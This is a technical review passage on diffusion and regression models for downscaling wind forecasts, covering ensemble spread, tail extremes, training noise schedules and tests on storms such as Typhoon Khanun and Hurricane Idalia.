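The ensemble's spread matters most for rare winds. If the ensemble mean is 20 m/s and the true uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3 m/s, the chance of wind above 25 m/s is 4.8 per cent. An ensemble with a spread of 2 m/s gives 0.6 per cent and one with 4 m/s gives 10.6 per cent, so a spread that is a third too small divides the probability by about eight, and one that is a third too large roughly doubles it.

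The fault surprised the team, because diffusion models for ordinary images tend to vary too much. They suggest the noise levels in training, the large grid or the weighting of the loss as possible causes. Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues point to overfitting as another weakness of a regression base. If the network's errors are 1.0 m/s on the training days but 1.3 m/s on new days, the diffusion stage learns residuals that are 23 per cent too small for the new days. They therefore use plain interpolation as the base.

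*Mind the Residual Gap* (2026) found the same narrow spread in CorrDiff when downscaling real wind data. In an example from about 20 km up in the atmosphere, the regression stage made large-scale errors that the diffusion stage should have corrected, but the diffusion residuals were small and all 12 members looked much alike. ReMatch, the alternative that the study proposes, produced larger and more varied residuals that corrected more of the error. Because the example is so far above the surface, it is weak evidence of how either method handles a gale at 10 metres.

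A narrow ensemble can still show roughly where the forecast is least certain. Sun trained CorrDiff on 3 km data for China and sorted the grid points at a single time into four groups by the variance among 20 members. For every variable, the regression network's error fell markedly from the highest-variance group to the lowest.

If the size of an ensemble's spread is the only problem, a simple correction may be enough. *Generative Unsupervised Downscaling of Climate Models via Domain Alignment* (2026) presents SerpentFlow, a generative wind downscaler that creates fine detail from random noise. Its ensemble was too narrow when the noise had the same strength as in training. Multiplying the noise by 1.1 greatly improved the calibration without retraining, but a factor of 1.2 made the spread too large and the individual fields less realistic. A single factor tuned on all weather may not suit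 storms, so a tester should check it separately in strong winds.

### Why diffusion models can miss the tail

A diffusion model learns to create a storm only if its training includes noise strong enough to hide one completely. Because a storm covers many grid cells, hiding it takes much stronger noise than hiding the wind in a single cell.

Suppose a cyclone's residual is 3 standard deviations in each of 400 cells, and the added noise is 12 standard deviations. The noise hides the cyclone in any single cell, but a network can combine all 400 cells, which averages out the random noise but not the storm. The combined signal is 3 × √400 = 60, five times the noise. The denoiser can therefore still detect the cyclone easily, so it is trained only to remove noise from a storm that is already there.

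The model starts each new field from pure noise, which contains no storm. At a noise strength of 12, the starting field would have to be five standard deviations from its mean to resemble this cyclone as closely as the training examples did, which almost never happens. The denoiser therefore tends to treat the field as ordinary weather and refine it accordingly. If sampling starts from a noise level of 10,000, the missing storm signal of 60 is negligible, and a denoiser trained at that level has to rely on the coarse input to tell whether there should be a storm.

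Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues ran into this problem with their ECMWF downscaler, Anemoi-D², which refines 100 km forecasts to 30 km. The standard recipe from image generation draws training noise levels with a median of 0.3 standard deviations, and only about one in a thousand exceeds 12. Weak noise suits a downscaler in one way, because it hides only the fine detail and the coarse input supplies the rest. But their fields have 421,120 points and 68 variables, and they found that real structure remained detectable even under very strong noise.

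They therefore trained the model for a million steps with the standard noise, then for 100,000 steps at a much lower learning rate with noise levels up to 10,000. The training data were pairs of past ECMWF forecasts from the same starting conditions, one at each resolution.

The test on Hurricane Idalia pooled one- to five-day forecasts started between 26 and 30 August 2023. Before the second stage, with sampling from a noise level of 80, the model missed the target ensemble's strongest winds and lowest pressures. Afterwards, with sampling from very high noise, its distributions matched the target's tails, except that it slightly underestimated the peak wind. The team reports similar improvements for four other cyclones from the same month, including Hilary.

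The evidence is limited because the test combined fine-tuning with higher starting noise, so it cannot separate their effects. The paper also gives the maximum noise as 10,000 in its method description and 100,000 in the Idalia test. The team reserved 2023 for validation, so the August storms may have influenced the choice of settings. The target is a 30 km forecast, which is too coarse for a realistic eyewall, and the team did not expect the target or the downscaled fields to reach Idalia's observed minimum pressure of about 942 hPa.

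Unlike CorrDiff's ensemble, Anemoi-D²'s spreads too widely. In tests against weather stations in February 2024, it had a better CRPS than its 100 km input for 10-metre wind, but its members differed more than those of the target ensemble. This may be partly because the coarse and fine forecasts in the training pairs drift apart over time, and the network learns that drift as if it were uncertainty about the fine detail. It would then add this spread to members that already differ in their large-scale weather. The team did not test this explanation, though it limited the training pairs to three days to keep the drift small.

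Quantile mapping can also correct the tail after sampling. *Generative climate downscaling enables high-resolution compound risk assessment by preserving multivariate dependencies* notes that diffusion models tend to produce too few extreme patterns and that their output can have systematic offsets. In its test over Japan, quantile mapping cut the diffusion model's RMSE for daily maximum temperature from 3.4 to 1.4 °C and left the relationships between variables almost unchanged. The study did not include wind. Quantile mapping should work better on generated fields than on regression fields, because it can strengthen a narrow wind band but cannot narrow a smeared one.

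### How HiROv2's training changed

Kwa and colleagues had to handle a wider range of extremes because HiROv2 generates rain as well as wind and pressure. In the strongest storms, rain can be more than ten standard deviations from its mean and, in the units of the loss, ten times as extreme as the wind. The earlier version, which produced only rain, used noise levels above 10 in fewer than 3 per cent of its training samples. The new version samples noise levels uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold range gets an equal share of the training samples.

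This change improved extreme rain but had no significant effect on the tails of wind or pressure. High noise therefore did not fully correct the wind extremes, in contrast to the ECMWF result, although the two models started from different noise settings. A single denoiser trained on the full noise range, from 0.005 to 2,000, still underestimated the most extreme winds.

The team then trained two denoisers. One handles noise above 200, during the early steps of sampling, and the other handles everything below. They chose 200 because it would have been a suitable maximum if the model had produced only wind and pressure. They also changed the loss of the low-noise denoiser in two ways. They multiplied the rain error by 0.2, so that heavy rain would not dominate the training in storms, and they reduced the weight of the weakest noise. In the standard method, the loss at noise level σ has the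 weight

λ(σ) = [(σ² + 1)/σ²]^a

with a = 1, in units where the data have a standard deviation of 1. Errors at σ = 0.05 then count about 200 times as much as errors at σ = 1. The team found that this put too much emphasis on the smallest features at the expense of larger ones and extreme values. With a = 0.75, the ratio falls to about 53.

The third change was to make training patches centred within 30° of the equator eight times as likely to be drawn, because tropical cyclones are rare. This raised their share of the training from roughly half to well over four fifths. The change improved the modelled extremes of wind and rain in cyclones, and the team found no significant loss of skill elsewhere.

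These changes led to the close match in the year-long wind distribution, although peaks in the strongest cyclones and the Bora winds at Senj remained too weak. The single-denoiser version already included the tropical oversampling, so most of the later improvement in the wind tail came from splitting the denoiser and changing its loss. Kwa and colleagues made those two changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

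The way HiROv2 samples large maps may also affect peak winds. It generates them in patches 16° wide and averages neighbouring patches where they overlap by 1°. If two patches have independent fine detail, averaging partly cancels it, just as averaging two members of ensemble E with bands in different places gives two bands of 20 m/s instead of one of 30 m/s. About an eighth of a large map lies in these overlaps, and a cyclone in the middle of a patch is unaffected.

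HiROv2 also generates each six-hourly field separately, so a cyclone's peak wind jumps from one field to the next. This can make the storm's lifetime maximum too high even when every field is realistic. For example, if the predictable part of the peak is 50 m/s throughout eight fields and the unpredictable part has a standard deviation of 5 m/s, the highest of the eight peaks averages 57 m/s when the unpredictable part is drawn afresh each time. If the unpredictable part persisted through the storm, the average would be 50 m/s. Real storms fall somewhere in between, so the lifetime maximum needs its own comparison with the reference.

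### Tests driven by real forecasts

Most of the results above used analyses or coarsened references as input, which are sharper than the forecasts a downscaler receives in daily use. Sun's team also tested its system for China on real forecasts. The team trained CorrDiff to refine ERA5 to a 3 km Chinese reanalysis for 2019–2022, on a grid about 20 times the size of Taiwan's, and first tested it with ERA5 as input. The table compares its errors for the eastward 10-metre wind, in m/s, with those in Taiwan.

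| Test | Interpolated ERA5, absolute error | Regression, absolute error | Diffusion, absolute error | Diffusion, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 205 times, mean of 32 members | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| China, 984 times, one member | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |
| China, 24 times, one member for the error | – | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.55 |

In both Chinese tests, the error of a single diffusion model member is 40 per cent higher than the regression network's, almost exactly the factor of √2 that theory predicts for a perfect generative model. Sun nevertheless describes the diffusion model's higher error as a major drawback. The Taiwan team averaged its members before computing the error, which removes most of the difference. The diffusion model's CRPS is about a quarter better than the regression network's.

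The team then applied the same networks to forecasts up to three days ahead from two global models, the machine-learning emulator SFF and the Chinese weather service's physics-based CMA-GFS. The quality of the downscaled forecasts depended largely on the quality of the coarse ones, and they ranked in the same order as their inputs, with ERA5-based SFF forecasts ahead of CMA-GFS for most variables.

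In forecasts of Typhoon Khanun that started on 30 July 2023, SFF followed by the regression downscaler produced the smoothest winds because both networks smoothed the storm. CorrDiff reduced the smoothing considerably, but Sun found that none of the learned systems clearly captured the typhoon's fine structure. At one forecast time, the absolute errors in wind speed were 2.18 m/s for SFF with regression, 4.82 m/s for CMA-GFS with regression and 5.24 m/s for the 3 km physics model, CMA-MESO. The smoothest field had less than half the error of the sharpest because SFF had put the storm's centre closer to its true position, and the double penalty raised the errors of the other two.

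According to Sun, oversmoothing in the emulator also weakened ordinary winds. Averaged over the whole area, the downscaled SFF winds were weaker than the downscaled CMA-GFS winds. A downscaler trained on ERA5 learns how much detail goes with a reanalysis field of a given strength, so if a forecast weakens a storm, the downscaler adds the detail of a weaker storm. Fine-tuning on operational forecasts, as Sun proposes, or blurring the training input, as the developers at Jua did, might correct part of this.

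CorrDiff's advantage was much clearer for radar reflectivity in Khanun. The regression network produced far too few values above 50 dBZ, which indicate very heavy rain. CorrDiff came closer to the reanalysis than the physics model did during the first day. Mardani and colleagues likewise found that, over Taiwan, the diffusion stage improved reflectivity more than the other variables.

The Korean system that Lee describes (October 2026) gave similar results for wind. Its regression stage lowered the wind error relative to ERA5 and raised the correlation with the target, while the diffusion stage added variability but also increased the error. A sharper field with partly random detail should have a higher error, so the result does not show that the diffusion stage failed, or that the extra variability improved strong winds.

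The clearest gain was for heat. Lee then applied the system, without further training, to forecasts up to 12 days ahead from ECMWF's emulator AIFS, and checked a July 2026 heatwave against 47 stations. CorrDiff had lower temperature errors than the regression stage and missed fewer hot hours. It also detected temperatures of at least 33 °C better than the raw AIFS forecast, but had a higher RMSE and a lower spatial correlation. A similar station test during a windstorm, scoring winds above each station's 99th percentile, would show whether the gain carries over to wind.

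### When a regression model is enough

Regression is a good choice where the coarse flow and the terrain determine the fine-scale wind, as in the ECMWF team's Himalayan example. The regression network in *IPSL-AID* also came close to the reference, but that test refined fields only to 0.25°, and wind errors were larger along coasts and steep slopes than elsewhere.

Winds over the sea are a harder test for generative models. In the Shanghai typhoon system, Niu and colleagues found that a single diffusion member closely matched the reference wind over both land and ocean, while the regression field was too smooth. In the Atlantic, *Kilometer-Scale AI Downscaling of Atlantic Hurricanes with Generative Ensembles* reports better wind scores for the generative system only at 25 and 30 m/s. A generative model may therefore add little for users concerned with winds up to 20 m/s, but those who need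 eyewall winds have good reason to use one.

Regression also suits users who want a single best estimate, such as the expected wind at a site. A generative model gives that estimate only as the average of many members, and the average is as smooth as a regression field. Fahad and colleagues found that individual members had nearly realistic spectra over the United States. But the wind-speed RMSE of their 16-member mean was only 8 per cent lower than that of the 25 km input, compared with 27 per cent lower for temperature.

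Generating an ensemble to average also takes a lot of computation. CorrDiff's sampler runs the denoiser twice in each of its 18 steps except the last, so it needs 35 runs per member and 1,120 for an ensemble of 32. The regression stage needs one run and had almost the same absolute error for wind over Taiwan. The extra computation is worthwhile only if someone uses the individual members, for example to estimate the chance of winds above 25 m/s or the load on a structure.

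Developers can check which case applies before they train a diffusion model. A well-trained regression network keeps the share of the variance that its input determines, as the amplitude rule shows. If its power at wavelengths of 10 to 20 km over a mountain range is 90 per cent of the reference's, its waves have about 95 per cent of the true amplitude, and a generative model can add little. If its power over the sea is 20 per cent of the reference's, its waves have less than half the true amplitude. The check should use only windy days, because a network that does well in ordinary weather may still lose most of the detail in a storm.
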